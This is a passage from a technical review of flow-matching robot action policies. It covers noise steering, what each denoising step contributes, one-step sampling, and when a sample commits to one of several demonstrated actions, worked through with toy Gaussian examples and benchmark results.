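The second row is the most useful for interpretation because it uses the same weights as the first. Subtracting the mean also removes about a tenth of the noise's total energy (the sum of its squared values), but the controls rule out this loss as the cause of the improvement. Shrinking all the noise to remove the same energy gave 93.5% success on LIBERO, and removing one of five other patterns over time gave between 93.4% and 94.6%. When Lee and colleagues removed the mean and then scaled the noise back up to its original energy, success was 96.8%.

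Each real-robot percentage comes from 50 trials, five on each of ten tasks. The combined correction clearly helped π0.5, whose rise from 40% to 68% has a 95% interval of 8 to 45 percentage points, and GR00T N1.7 improved by a similar amount. The interval for removing the mean alone includes zero on both models, so we can't tell from these trials how much that step contributes. The unmodified π0.5 often pressed down into objects until the robot stopped, and this failure disappeared with both corrections. Two tasks, which involved hanging or moving cups, stayed almost unsolved in every version.

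Training on opposite pairs reduced π0.5's gain from 0.87 to 0.55 without changing the direction of the push. Lee and colleagues warn that such training may also suppress useful variety when a task has several valid solutions.

### Noise as a control input

If the noise affects the action predictably, one can choose the noise instead of drawing it at random. In DSRL (diffusion steering via reinforcement learning), a method by Wagenmaker and colleagues, a small second network receives the observation and outputs the initial noise. Reinforcement learning trains this network by trial and error to earn a reward for completing the task. The robot policy stays frozen, and the method needs access only to the policy's inputs and outputs.

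On a LIBERO task absent from π0's fine-tuning data, DSRL raised success from about 20% to about 100% after roughly 10,000 steps of practice. On a real robot, π0 switched on a toaster in 5 of 20 attempts before steering and in 18 of 20 after it. Success at putting a spoon on a plate rose from 15 to 19 of 20 attempts, which could be chance.

Searching all 1,600 noise values of π0 proved difficult, so Wagenmaker and colleagues had the second network output 32 numbers and repeated them at each of the 50 steps. Noise that is the same at every step equals its temporal mean. DSRL therefore steered π0 through the same component that Lee and colleagues later identified, though neither experiment shows that this is why DSRL worked.

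Repeating the noise can also reduce success. If the 32 repeated numbers are ordinary Gaussian draws, their averages over the chunk have a standard deviation of 1 instead of the usual 0.14. *LoRN* (Liu, Anwar and colleagues, 2026) tested repeated noise before any steering network was trained. π0's success fell from 29% to 5% on one LIBERO task and from 71% to 22% on a two-armed task. Noise of the same overall magnitude without the repetition left success almost unchanged, at 28.6% and 69%. The unusually large averages are a plausible reason for the drop.

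In *You've Got a Golden Ticket*, Patil, Biza and colleagues do without the second network. They look for one noise vector, a "golden ticket", that the policy can reuse at every call, whatever it observes. They draw random candidates, run complete rollouts with each one held fixed, and keep the candidate with the highest average reward. They then test it on new starting positions, because it may suit only those used in the search. Using the chosen vector improved success on 38 of 43 tasks. On real robots, the relative gains were 18% for picking up an object and 60% for pushing one, with fewer than 150 search rollouts per task. A vector found for one task sometimes helped on related tasks too.

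Since a golden ticket can't respond to the scene, its benefit must come from something that holds across many observations. This need not be a special property of the vector, because fixing the noise also stops it from changing between policy calls, which could make the motion steadier. Lee and colleagues found that starting π0.5 from all zeros at every call raised LIBERO success from 93.8% to 95.7%, without searching for a vector.

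### Running the flow backwards

Flow reversal finds the noise for a desired action without trial and error. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robotic Generalist Policies via Flow Reversal Steering*, begin with a rough action, such as moving the hand straight to the right. They treat it as a finished chunk at tau = 1 and step back to tau = 0:

new x = x - 0.1 · v(x, tau, observation)

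The result is an estimate of the noise that would have produced this action. Running the policy forward from that noise gives the action chunk that the robot executes.

With infinitely small steps, the round trip would return the rough action unchanged. With ten steps it doesn't, because the backward and forward steps evaluate the velocity at different points. Tang and colleagues use this error, and the Gaussian formula shows how large it can be. If the demonstrated action has mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.1, and the rough action is 0.9, exact reversal gives a noise value of 3, which leads back to 0.9. Ten Euler steps each way give a noise value of about 1.85 and a final action of about 0.71, so the round trip moves an unusual rough action most of the way back to what demonstrators normally do.

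Tang and colleagues used a vision-language model to choose rough directions for versions of π0.5 that had not trained on the test tasks. On 42 LIBERO tasks, the unsteered policy succeeded at most once in 50 attempts. Flow reversal raised success by at least ten percentage points on 11 of them. A simpler method, which drew several random noise samples and executed the action closest to the suggested direction, helped on only three. On these tasks, the policy seems to have been able to produce helpful actions but very unlikely to do so from random noise. The vision-language model's actions were not enough by themselves, since executing them directly lowered performance overall.

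### Video noise and action noise

Some newer policies, called world-action models, predict future video frames and robot actions together. They start from two noise arrays, one for the video and one for the actions. In the LoRN study, Liu and colleagues redrew one array while holding the other fixed and measured how much the actions changed. In Cosmos3-Edge, redrawing the video noise changed the actions 6.1 times as much as redrawing the action noise. The ratio was 5.5 in DreamZero-14B and 3.3 in DreamZero-5B.

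This suggests that the commands depend heavily on the future the model is predicting, but the video and action noise arrays also differ in size. Cosmos3-Edge has 506,880 noise values for the video and only 256 for the actions. In a crossed design, such models have three inputs, which are the observation, the video noise and the action noise. Fixing only the action noise still lets the video noise, the larger source of randomness, vary.

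LoRN (low-rank noise steering) controls the video noise with a small network that outputs 32 numbers, which a fixed random matrix turns into a full-sized noise array of typical length. Across ten combinations of model and task, average success was 43.0% without steering, 50.1% with DSRL on the action noise, and 69.2% with video steering. However, an input with more influence on the commands was not always more useful. On the moka pot task with DreamZero-5B, video steering scored 48%, below the 56% without steering, while DSRL on the action noise reached 69%.

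Cosmos3-Edge failed when Liu and colleagues changed the length of its noise by more than 5%, whereas DreamZero-14B tolerated anything from 0.1 to 1.2 times the normal length. An experiment that edits the noise should therefore check its length first, or it may only measure how the network reacts to unfamiliar input.

### What the noise can reach

Steering can draw out behaviour that a policy almost never shows on its own. GR00T N1.7 failed all ten real-robot attempts to put a cube in a bowl without steering, but succeeded in six of ten when steered by a LoRN network trained only in simulation. Liu and colleagues conclude that the policy already represented the behaviour and that random noise didn't reliably elicit it.

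That conclusion calls for caution. In the Gaussian formula, for any action, some noise value produces it, provided the demonstrations vary at all. The existence of such a noise value is therefore weak evidence about what a policy has learned. It is stronger evidence if the noise is also typical of the noise used in training. LoRN keeps the length of the noise vector typical, but a vector of typical length can still be very unusual in other ways, as repeated noise is. The steering network also adds information, because it observes the scene and was trained on the task with a reward. The GR00T result shows that the frozen policy can carry out the task when something else chooses the noise at every call.

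Choosing the noise can change the action only within limits. Wagenmaker and colleagues note that a policy trained on very narrow data may offer too few different actions to choose from, and that they cannot predict the possible improvement in advance. Many noise samples may lead to nearly the same action.

All these methods treat the denoiser as a black box. Lee and colleagues come closest to explaining the mechanism, because they identify a property of the noise that predicts the action and show that removing it changes the outcome. But their derivation holds for any network that learns the ideal velocity field, so it can't show which layers transmit the temporal mean. Comparing the initial noise with finished chunks also doesn't show at which denoising step the outcome was determined.

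## What each denoising step contributes, and how to draw it

A policy call starts from noise and produces a few half-finished action chunks before the finished one. According to *Hardware Acceleration of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), π0.5 takes ten denoising steps, and GR00T N1.5 and N1.6 take four. A half-finished chunk has the same array shape as a finished one, so we can plot it as a motion, however jagged.

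### Plotting a policy call

Push-T is the easiest case to draw because its chunks are already 2D paths. A useful plot shows both the noisy chunk x and the predicted clean action x + (1 - tau)v at every denoising step. At the start, the noisy chunk is a scribble, while the predicted clean action may already resemble a movement. At the last Euler step, the predicted clean action is exactly the chunk the robot receives, because this step covers all the remaining flow time.

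Before a robot arm's actions are drawn, the network's normalised outputs have to be converted to physical units and any padding removed. *Let It Be Simple* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps only seven of the 32 numbers in each LIBERO command, because the rest are padding. LIBERO's commands are relative, so the hand's path is their running sum. But a running sum of pure noise is a random walk, which can look like a deliberate curve. Plotting each coordinate against the command number avoids this problem, and it is the only sensible way to show the gripper.

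The noisy chunk and the predicted clean action can suggest quite different things about when the work happens. Take the single-number policy again, with demonstrated actions of mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.1, and start from noise of -0.8. An ideal velocity field and ten Euler steps give these values:

| Flow time tau | Noisy action x | Predicted clean action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | -0.80 | 0.600 |
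| 0.5 | -0.10 | 0.592 |
| 0.8 | 0.31 | 0.571 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.551 |
| 1.0 | 0.55 | |

A plot of the predicted clean action shows what each denoising step contributes better than a plot of the noisy action. The noisy action moves by 0.11 to 0.14 at each of the ten steps, which makes their contributions look about equal. The predicted clean action starts at the average demonstrated action, and more than four fifths of its change comes in the second half of the call, when the steps add the individual variation determined by this noise sample.

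### Velocity arrows on a slice

You can draw the velocity field by fixing the observation, the flow time and one noisy chunk from a real run, then varying two of the chunk's numbers over a grid. At each grid point, you run the network once and draw the two matching components of v as an arrow. A Push-T chunk of 16 commands has 32 numbers, so the other 30 stay fixed, while in π0 the other 1,598 do.

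Such a picture can mislead. The field changes with flow time, so following the arrows across the page does not trace a sample's path. In the policy whose only demonstrated action is 0.6, the velocity at x = 0 rises from 0.6 at tau = 0 to 6 at tau = 0.9. Samples are also far from x = 0 by then. The training mixtures at tau = 0.9 cluster around 0.54 with a standard deviation of 0.1, so an arrow at x = 0 shows how the network extrapolates. Plotting some real samples over the arrows shows which arrows matter.

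The slice also doesn't show the other numbers in the chunk, which change too. After one step, a real sample has left the slice, and the arrows around its new position may look different.

Paths from different noise samples can appear to cross in a plot of only two coordinates. With exact integration, two paths can't be at the same point in the full space at the same flow time before tau = 1. The velocity depends only on x, tau and the observation, so two samples with the same x at the same tau would stay identical from then on. A crossing in the plot therefore means that the samples differ in a coordinate that isn't shown, or that they passed the same place at different flow times.

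An arrow does not necessarily point to an action a demonstrator took, because it is an average over many pairs of noise and action, as *SnapFlow* (2026) points out.

Chen and colleagues draw slices of the initial noise instead. They take one noise sample and find the two directions in which a small change to it alters the finished chunk most. They then run the full policy at each point on a grid in that plane and record how strongly the chunk responds to small changes in the noise there. The Gaussian formula from the previous section gives the same response everywhere, equal to the demonstrators' standard deviation along the direction in which they vary most. In the trained policies, the response was mostly below 1, so the policy shrank differences in noise, but narrow ridges of stronger response appeared near moments when the gripper switches. Crossing a ridge moved the switch to another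 command in the chunk.

They examined 32 such events, chosen for high sensitivity. In 81% of them, the gripper command that responded most was within two commands of the recorded switch. The ridges therefore seem to mark real decisions about timing, though an unselected sample would better show how common they are.

### Executing the first prediction

A policy that takes a single Euler step from tau = 0 to tau = 1 outputs x + v, the first predicted clean action. Running a policy with one step therefore tests how much of the task this first prediction solves. Chen and colleagues ran this test on the published weights of π0 and π0.5, and on a small policy of their own. The table gives success rates on LIBERO in percent.

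| Policy | Steps | Spatial | Object | Goal | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 10 | 99.0 | 99.4 | 98.0 | 94.2 |
| π0.5 | 1 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 98.8 | 95.6 |
| π0 | 10 | 95.4 | 97.6 | 96.0 | 85.6 |
| π0 | 1 | 95.4 | 97.6 | 96.0 | 82.2 |
| Small policy, uniform flow times | 10 | 96.6 | 96.2 | 93.2 | 80.8 |
| Small policy, uniform flow times | 1 | 88.8 | 92.8 | 90.2 | 70.2 |
| Small policy, weighted toward noise | 10 | 93.4 | 96.8 | 91.4 | 63.4 |
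| Small policy, weighted toward noise | 1 | 96.4 | 99.6 | 96.8 | 85.2 |

Using one denoising step instead of ten made no measurable difference to π0.5's success rate. π0's fell by 3.4 points on LIBERO-10, which could be chance with 500 attempts per suite. When fine-tuned versions of π0.5 were tested on tasks with a real two-armed robot, one step did as well as ten at inserting a battery, better at sealing a bottle and worse at the Tower of Hanoi.

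Results from the small policy show that the value of the later steps also depends on training. When Chen and colleagues drew flow times evenly during training, ten steps were clearly better than one. When they shifted the draws toward the noise end, so that a flow time of 0.5 became 0.2, for example, one step beat ten on every suite. The network had trained less on partly denoised chunks, and the later steps made a good first prediction worse. With a stronger shift, ten steps scored 22.6% on LIBERO-10, compared with 78.0% for one step.

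A short calculation suggests why a single step can work so well. At tau = 0, the ideal prediction is the average demonstrated action for the observation, so its expected squared error equals the variance of those actions. Chen and colleagues argue, much as Black and colleagues did, that actions vary far less given an observation than images do given a text prompt. They think this is why image generators rarely work in one step without special training.

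They also measured the velocity error at each flow time. In every robot policy they tested, it was lowest at the noise end and rose steadily toward the finished action. The predicted clean action can become more accurate while the velocity error rises. In the example with standard deviation 0.1, even an ideal network has a squared velocity error of 0.01 at tau = 0 and 0.55 at tau = 0.9. Multiplying by (1 - tau)² gives the squared error of the predicted clean action, which falls from 0.01 to 0.0055.

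One-step and multi-step denoising can succeed equally often while producing different actions. The one-step action differed from that of a 128-step reference run by 1.7% to 19%, depending on the model, but errors of this size evidently have little effect on success on LIBERO. On LIBERO-10, one step was best for chunks of ten commands, but ten steps did better as the chunks grew toward 40. On LIBERO-Plus, one step matched or beat ten at every chunk length, so the best number of steps seems to depend on both the task and the chunk length.

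*VITA* (2025) makes even more of the decision before denoising. Its flow starts from encoded images instead of noise, and a decoder can turn them into a rough path before the first step.

### What a second pass adds

If the average action is usually good enough, plain regression should work as well as flow matching. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 28 benchmarks, using the same networks for both. Flow policies were more than 5% better on only a few tasks, mainly ones that need precision, such as fitting a hook into a narrow base (Tool-Hang). Pan and colleagues suspect that earlier comparisons gave regression weaker networks.

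Pan and colleagues tested whether multiple modes explain the remaining advantage of flow policies. They sampled actions in situations chosen to be ambiguous and found a single cluster in each. With the Push-T tool on the block's axis of symmetry, every sampled path went to the same side, whereas Chi and colleagues saw paths to both sides in their case study. Pan and colleagues also drew 64 samples per policy call and executed their average, which should fail badly if the samples went opposite ways. Success fell only from 0.97 to 0.95 on Push-T, from 0.99 to 0.97 in a simulated kitchen and from 0.80 to 0.76 on Tool-Hang.

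They think demonstrations rarely contain two conflicting actions for nearly the same observation, because observations have so many dimensions and demonstrations are few. The policy can then learn one action per observation and switch quickly between routes as the observation changes. This applies to the benchmarks they tested, mostly with one task per policy. They leave open how much multimodality occurs in multi-task training.

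One of their controls is less conclusive than they suggest. They collected new demonstrations from a flow policy that always started from zero noise, so each observation had exactly one action. Flow still beat regression, by 0.72 to 0.64, but on the original human data it had won by 0.78 to 0.58. More than half of flow's advantage disappeared without the human variation, and some of that lost advantage may have come from hidden multimodality.

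To find the source of the rest, they built a policy with only two passes, the minimal iterative policy (MIP). It contains no randomness when it runs:

first estimate = network(observation, 0, tau = 0)

action = network(observation, 0.9 · first estimate, tau = 0.9)

Both passes learn to predict the demonstrated action under a squared-error loss. In the second pass, the training input is 0.9 times the demonstrated action plus 0.1 times Gaussian noise, so the network trains on slightly wrong estimates, similar to those its first pass will produce.

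MIP matched flow policies across the benchmarks. In fine-tuned versions of π0, it scored 82.2% on LIBERO-10, against 81.6% for flow and 78.0% for regression. It needed both a second pass and noise in training to outperform regression. A one-pass policy with noise in training did no better than regression, and a two-pass policy without noise did worse. Performance also fell below regression in a variant with no training target for the intermediate estimate, and in another where the network had no input indicating which pass it was on.

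The last variant suggests that the same weights do different jobs at different steps. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a fixed schedule of K steps produces only K distinct sets of modulation vectors per layer. A ten-step π0.5 therefore has only ten settings of its action expert, so one can list and compare them all.

The role of the second pass is less clear. Regression, MIP and flow had about the same error on held-out demonstrations, but when Pan and colleagues disturbed the robot's state, MIP and flow produced actions closer than regression's to combinations of what experts did in neighbouring states. Their Push-T drawings seem to show a similar effect. With few steps, some paths run straight into the block, and with more steps they go round it. Pan and colleagues say they know of no mechanism that explains why iteration has this effect.

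Pan and colleagues' results differ from Chen and colleagues' on one point, although both studies tested nearly the same one-pass policy, trained only on pure noise. The policy only matched regression in Pan's study, but in Chen's it reached 96.2% on LIBERO's Goal suite, where a version with a learned starting point instead of noise reached about 59%. The networks and tasks differ, so neither result establishes a general rule about noise in training.

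### How much changes from step to step

To make policies faster, engineers have measured how similar consecutive steps are. *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026) compared the size of the predicted velocity with that of its training target over ten steps and 15 trajectories, and found an average difference of 0.775%. The direction changed most at the end, which led to a scheme with one long step followed by a short one. This late change in direction agrees with the Gaussian example. The stable size is weaker evidence, since much of the velocity just removes the initial noise and carries little information about the action.

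In *Dream-Tac* (2026), a model that also uses touch, the outputs of neighbouring denoising steps had an average cosine similarity of 0.997, which corresponds to an angle of 4.4 degrees. Nine such turns in the same direction would add up to 40 degrees, so high similarity between neighbours doesn't mean that the first and last steps agree. The code for the denoising step did not predict how much the action changed.

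Reusing old activations is a stronger test, because it shows whether the differences between steps affect success. In *Block-wise Adaptive Caching for Accelerating Diffusion Policy*, Ji, Meng and colleagues (2025) recomputed the blocks of a transformer Diffusion Policy at only some steps and reused their last outputs in between. The similarity of a block's activations between steps varied over the call and from block to block. On demonstrations from people of mixed skill, the full policy had an average success rate of 0.76. Ten evenly spaced updates gave 0.53, and ten updates placed according to measured similarity gave 0.77.

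That comparison is somewhat uneven because the adaptive schedule forces extra updates in some blocks and needs about a third more computation. When Ji and colleagues changed only the timing of the updates on a smaller set of tasks, with computation held equal, success rose from 0.65 to 0.72. Some steps therefore contribute more new computation than others.

These methods sometimes failed when each block had its own schedule for recomputing its output. A feed-forward block recomputed from stale inputs, and its error rose above what keeping the old output would have caused. Moving activations between steps carries the same risk, because activations from different steps can form combinations that never occur in a normal call.

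*Reflex* (2026) tested how far later steps can correct an earlier state. It started calls from stored half-finished chunks instead of fresh noise, with the same number of steps left to run. On LIBERO-10, three policies gained at most 0.8 points, while π0.5 lost 7.0 and GR00T N1.5 lost 13.4. *Reflex* suggests the losses occur because a stored chunk can favour an action that doesn't suit the current observation, and a few steps may not undo this. *DRIFT* (Tae and Lee, 2026) likewise found that distorting π0's observations matters most in the early denoising steps and little in the late ones.

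The computation repeated at each denoising step may also be fairly simple. When Pham and colleagues replaced π0.5's action expert with one a tenth of its size, the average success rate on LIBERO rose by about one percentage point across three training runs.

### Giving each step credit for the outcome

Distances between activations or actions don't show whether a change helped the robot. *DIA*, by Sohal, Zhao and colleagues (2026), measures steps by expected reward. It is a reinforcement-learning method with a critic, a network that predicts future reward. The critic reads the observation and a half-finished chunk and estimates the value V of continuing from there. The credit for denoising step k is the change in this estimate:

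credit(k) = V(after step k) - V(before step k)

If the expected success is 50% before a step and 80% after it, the step's credit is 30 percentage points. If the critic is accurate, the credits add up to the value of the finished chunk minus the value expected at the initial noise.

Sohal and colleagues use the credits to fine-tune diffusion policies. An earlier method, DPPO, gives every denoising step in a call the same credit, apart from a fixed weighting by position. On a two-armed transport task, DIA earned 23% more reward than DPPO with almost the same success rate (91% against 90%). On lamp assembly, it raised success from 35% to 47%. These gains are indirect evidence that the credit goes to the right steps, since a rough critic could also improve training.

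The measure needs a sampler that adds fresh noise at every step, as DDPM does. With a deterministic sampler, such as π0's, a perfect critic could predict the finished chunk's value from the start, so every later step would get zero credit. For such policies, asking when the action is decided can only be a question about the network's computation, such as when the predicted clean action stops changing.

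### When the network doesn't denoise ideally

Much of this reasoning treats the predicted clean action as the average of the actions still possible given x, which is true for an ideal network. In *Is Your Conditional Diffusion Model Actually Denoising?*, Pfrommer, Dou and colleagues (2025) measure how far trained networks depart from this ideal, using what they call Schedule Deviation.

They first draw many finished outputs from the model for one condition, such as an observation. They mix these with noise, as in training, and compute the ideal velocity v* for this set of outputs directly. The deviation at one flow time is then

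average of |∇·(v - v*) + (v - v*)·∇log p|

where p is the density of the noisy samples. The first term measures whether the extra velocity v - v* spreads samples out or squeezes them together, and the other whether it carries them toward denser or emptier regions. If the sum is zero everywhere, the samples are distributed as ideal denoising requires. Since v* comes from the model's own outputs, a model can imitate its data badly and still have no deviation.

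Pfrommer and colleagues found deviation in every setting they tried. Larger networks reduced it only slightly, and more training data sometimes increased it. The deviation was highest for the conditions where DDPM and DDIM sampling produced different results, although the two should agree for an ideal model with enough steps.

They attribute it to the network's smoothness. For a condition between two training examples, a network tends to blend their velocity fields. If each example has one possible action, the blend is the ideal field for an action in between. But if one example has a single action and the other has two modes, the blend is in general not the ideal field for any set of actions.

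A robot's observations rarely match its training observations exactly, so this should apply to robot policies too. But the experiments used small images and maze paths, not robot arms, and the measure takes a lot of computation for large outputs. Until someone measures it on a VLA, it is safer to read the predicted clean action as the point the current velocity leads to than as an average over possible actions.

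### What single-pass tools can explain

If the first prediction is close to the executed chunk, tools built for single-pass models can still give a useful approximation. One can run the action expert once at tau = 0, treat x + v as its output, and apply attribution or probing as usual. Comparing this output with the finished chunk shows, for each observation, how much the analysis leaves out. It probably leaves out the most for precise insertions, long chunks and the exact moment the gripper closes.

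But even if the first pass is enough on its own, it may not determine the action when the policy runs ten steps. In the earlier example with one demonstrated action, later steps erased the effect of an intervention on the first pass, even though a one-step policy would rely on that pass completely. The *Reflex* results suggest that π0.5's later steps don't repair everything, so its behaviour probably lies between full repair and full dependence on the first pass. If a policy succeeds as often with one step as π0.5 does on LIBERO, an experimenter can use one step throughout the study so that no later pass can hide the effect of an intervention.

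## When a sample settles on one of several possible actions

When demonstrators passed a block on the left and on the right equally often, the first predicted clean action lies midway between the two routes, and later denoising steps move the action chunk to one side. "Committing" to a side has at least three meanings, which can correspond to different steps in the same policy call.

With a deterministic sampler, the observation and the initial noise determine the finished action chunk, so in this sense the choice of action is settled before the first sampling step. One can map which noise leads to which mode by running the policy on a fixed observation from a few hundred noise samples and labeling each finished chunk by its mode. If two noise samples lead to different modes, repeatedly halving the line between them locates a border between modes. With a stochastic sampler, one can instead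 measure how often the same initial noise leads to the same mode when the later noise is redrawn.

The predicted clean action may lie between modes at first and move to one of them later. Researchers can measure when the prediction settles by labeling its mode at every denoising step and recording the last step at which the label changes. Predictions that are not close to any mode need an "undecided" label. *MOSAIC* (Bodmer, Rickenbach and colleagues, 2026), a method for controlling robot diffusion models, groups only finished outputs into modes, because estimates based on very noisy states can be inaccurate.

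A **re-noising test** mixes a finished action chunk with fresh noise to return it to flow time tau, then runs the remaining steps again. If the result usually has the original mode, a noisy chunk at that flow time already contains the choice of mode. The test measures the return rate, which is the share of repeats that end in the original mode, and plots it against tau.

### Two equally common demonstrations

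Let the action again be a single number, and let the demonstrations contain -1 (pass left) and +1 (pass right) equally often. The training mixture x then comes from one of two Gaussians, centred on -tau and +tau, each with standard deviation 1 - tau. Comparing their densities at x gives the probability of each demonstration, and the expected action is

expected action = tanh(x · tau / (1 - tau)²)

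The function tanh runs from -1 to +1 and is close to its argument near zero. An ideal network predicts the expected action as the clean action, and the velocity points from x toward that prediction. The expected action for the same x can differ greatly between flow times. At x = 0.2, it is 0.38 when tau is 0.5 and above 0.99 when tau is 0.8.

Starting from noise of 0.3, ten Euler steps give these values:

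| Flow time tau | Noisy action x | Predicted clean action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 0.4 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| 0.7 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| 0.8 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | |

The noisy action first moves toward the midpoint and then away from it. Near x = 0, the expected action is about x · tau / (1 - tau)², so the velocity points away from the midpoint once tau exceeds (1 - tau)², which happens at tau = (3 - √5) / 2, or about 0.38.

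With a deterministic sampler, the initial noise determines which action a sample reaches, so nothing is decided at 0.38. By symmetry, a sample at exactly zero stays there, and because paths can't cross, every positive noise value ends at +1 and every negative one at -1. Before 0.38, the field pulls samples toward the midpoint but never across it. The value 0.38 also depends on how x is scaled. Diffusion Policy's noise schedule keeps the total variance roughly constant, and with that scaling the deterministic field at the midpoint never points inward.

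The prediction settles later. If "settled" means within 0.5 of the final action, the prediction for the sample in the table settles between tau = 0.5 and 0.6. It is never on the wrong side because the demonstrations are split equally between the two actions. If 80% of demonstrations went right instead, the first prediction would be 0.6 for every noise sample, but the lowest fifth of noise values, those below about -0.84, would have to end at -1. Their predictions would start near +1 and finish at -1, even though the noise determined the outcome from the start.

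Re-noising turns a finished action of +1 into tau + (1 - tau) · noise, and the deterministic policy returns it to +1 whenever that value is positive. The return rate is therefore the probability that a standard Gaussian value exceeds -tau / (1 - tau), and it increases gradually with tau. The table also includes a chunk of 50 commands, all -1 in one mode and all +1 in the other.

| Flow time tau | Return rate, single number | Return rate, 50 commands |
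|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54% | 78% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 96% |
| 0.3 | 67% | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 99% | 100% |

The longer chunk's mode remains identifiable under much more noise because all 50 commands carry evidence about it. The flow starts pushing samples away from the midpoint between modes at a flow time of only 0.02. So in a ten-step policy, modes that differ throughout a long chunk may separate in the first two or three steps, while a choice that affects only a few commands can remain unsettled much longer.

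The number of steps also affects where a sample ends. From the same noise of 0.3, one Euler step ends at 0 and two steps end at 0.29, and neither is an action anyone demonstrated. *Two-Steps Diffusion Policy for Robotic Manipulation via Genetic Denoising* (2025) reports a related bias in Diffusion Policy, where fewer steps and less injected noise favour modes closer to zero. Running a policy with one step throughout makes interventions easier to interpret, but it is therefore no use for studying how the policy settles on one mode.

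### Symmetry breaking

Magnets show the same behaviour. A magnet has no preferred direction above a critical temperature, but when it cools below that temperature, its atoms line up one way or the other, even though the physical laws are the same for both directions. *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models* (Raya and Ambrogioni, 2023) applies this idea to diffusion, starting from the same two data points, -1 and +1.

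An analysis of a stochastic sampler found that the midpoint between two data points becomes unstable at a critical time, when the weight on the data in the noisy mixture reaches 0.6436. The same ratio of data to noise occurs at a flow time of about 0.46. Before the critical time, the process reverts to the midpoint, so early fluctuations die out. Afterwards, it reverts to the nearer data point. The outcome therefore depends almost entirely on the noise drawn around the critical time, and little on the initial noise. A DDPM policy and a flow-matching policy can therefore learn the same distribution of actions but settle on one at different times.

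Another definition ignores the sampler and looks only at the distribution of noisy samples. Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, use the word speciation for the point where samples of different classes separate. They predict it from the data's covariance. Let Λ be the variance of the data along the direction that best separates the classes. Speciation occurs when the contribution of Λ to the noisy samples is about as large as that of the noise, which in flow time means

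tau = 1 / (1 + √Λ)

For the two single-number demonstrations, Λ is 1 and tau is 0.5. *Some remarks on the connection between generative diffusion and optimal transport* (Biroli and Mézard, 2026) defines speciation as the time when the density along this direction becomes two-peaked, which also gives 0.5. For the 50-command chunk, Λ is 50 and tau is 0.12. *Mechanisms of speciation in generative Diffusion Models* (2026) works out conditions under which one density peak splits into two when the data has exact mirror symmetry.

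So the same toy problem has a critical flow time of 0.38 for the deterministic flow field, 0.46 for the stochastic drift and 0.5 for the density. *Steering Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models by Breaking Detailed Balance* (2026) also distinguishes definitions based on fixed points of the drift from those based on the curvature of the density. A paper that reports a commitment time for a robot policy needs to state which definition it used.

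Biroli and colleagues tested their prediction on trained image models with a cloning experiment. They paused generation, made two copies of the half-finished image, continued each with its own noise, and classified the resulting images. The probability that both copies ended in the same class rose from 0.5 for copies made early to 1 for copies made late. The predicted time matched this rise well on five image datasets with two classes each. Cloning needs a stochastic sampler because two copies in a deterministic sampler would stay identical, but re-noising works with either. Biroli and colleagues argue that their criterion for speciation also holds for deterministic flows because it depends only on the distribution of noisy samples.

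*A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data* (2024) applied re-noising to about 100,000 ImageNet samples. At an intermediate noise level, the class of the image changed suddenly, while some low-level features of the original survived. *Concurrence of Symmetry Breaking and Nonlocality Phase Transitions in Diffusion Models* (2026) found sharp class thresholds in two larger image models, DiT-XL and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, but these thresholds were not visible in the mean squared error between the original and regenerated images. A robot experiment should therefore label modes explicitly. A chunk that passes the block on the other side can keep the original's speed and gripper timing, so its distance from the original may not stand out.

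*Weighting Schedules Govern What and When Score-Based Generative Models Learn* (Klinger, Urfin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a network learns how common each mode is only from training at noise levels near speciation. In the analysis, a model trained only on cleaner samples learned where the modes were but not their proportions, however long it trained. Standard flow matching puts more of its training weight near speciation than standard diffusion does. The experiments used synthetic data, handwritten digits and human genomes. If the result also holds for robots, which the paper did not test, a policy could learn both routes round a block and still take them in the wrong proportions.

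### Policies with only one mode left

All of this assumes that the trained policy still has several modes, and many policies may not. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (*Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, 2026) tested this on Push-T with the block turned 180 degrees from its target, so turning it clockwise or counterclockwise works equally well. They put a mirrored copy of each demonstration in the same training batch, which gave both directions equal weight. They trained ten policies from different random seeds and ran each 50 times.

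On average, 97.6% of a policy's rollouts went in the same direction, and eight of the ten policies never went the other way. That direction varied between seeds, so the bias doesn't seem to come from the task itself.

For this observation, Zhang and colleagues computed the exact denoiser, which averages over the recorded expert chunks without a trained network. With the same sampler and number of steps, it produced both directions about equally often, so the sampler was not the cause. They also ran the exact denoiser and the trained policies from the same 256 noise samples and matched each result to the nearest expert chunk. The exact denoiser's results matched 174 different chunks, while those of the trained policies matched 2.6 on average, and three policies produced the same one every time.

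Pan and colleagues had also found a single mode on Push-T, and suggested this was because demonstrations rarely contain conflicting actions for nearly the same observation. That explanation doesn't fit here, because the exact denoiser had many action chunks of both kinds available for this one observation.

Zhang and colleagues instead trace the failure to the network's weak response near the split. They moved the noisy chunk along the line between the centres of the two modes and measured how much the predicted clean action changed. At the noise level where the modes begin to separate, it changed by 4.29 with the exact denoiser but only 0.24 with the trained policies, 5.6% as much. In the two-demonstration example, moving x from -0.5 to 0.5 at tau = 0.5 should change the expected action by 1.52. A network with 5.6% of this response would change it by 0.09, far too little to send samples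 to opposite sides.

They argue that ordinary training makes this response hard to learn because it pairs each action with random noise. Similar noisy chunks then have conflicting targets, and the network has to learn precisely how the average of those targets splits as the noise falls. If it learns too weak a response, small accidents of training can push every sample toward the same action.

Their remedy changes only how noise samples are paired with action chunks. Within each training batch, an assignment algorithm matches them to minimize the total distance between them. In the two-demonstration example, a large balanced batch would pair positive noise with +1 and negative noise with -1. The ideal first prediction from noise of 0.3 would then be 1 instead of 0, and no later step would have to separate the modes. Biroli and Mézard reach the same conclusion for high-dimensional data, where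 optimal pairing moves the split into an extremely short period at the start of generation.

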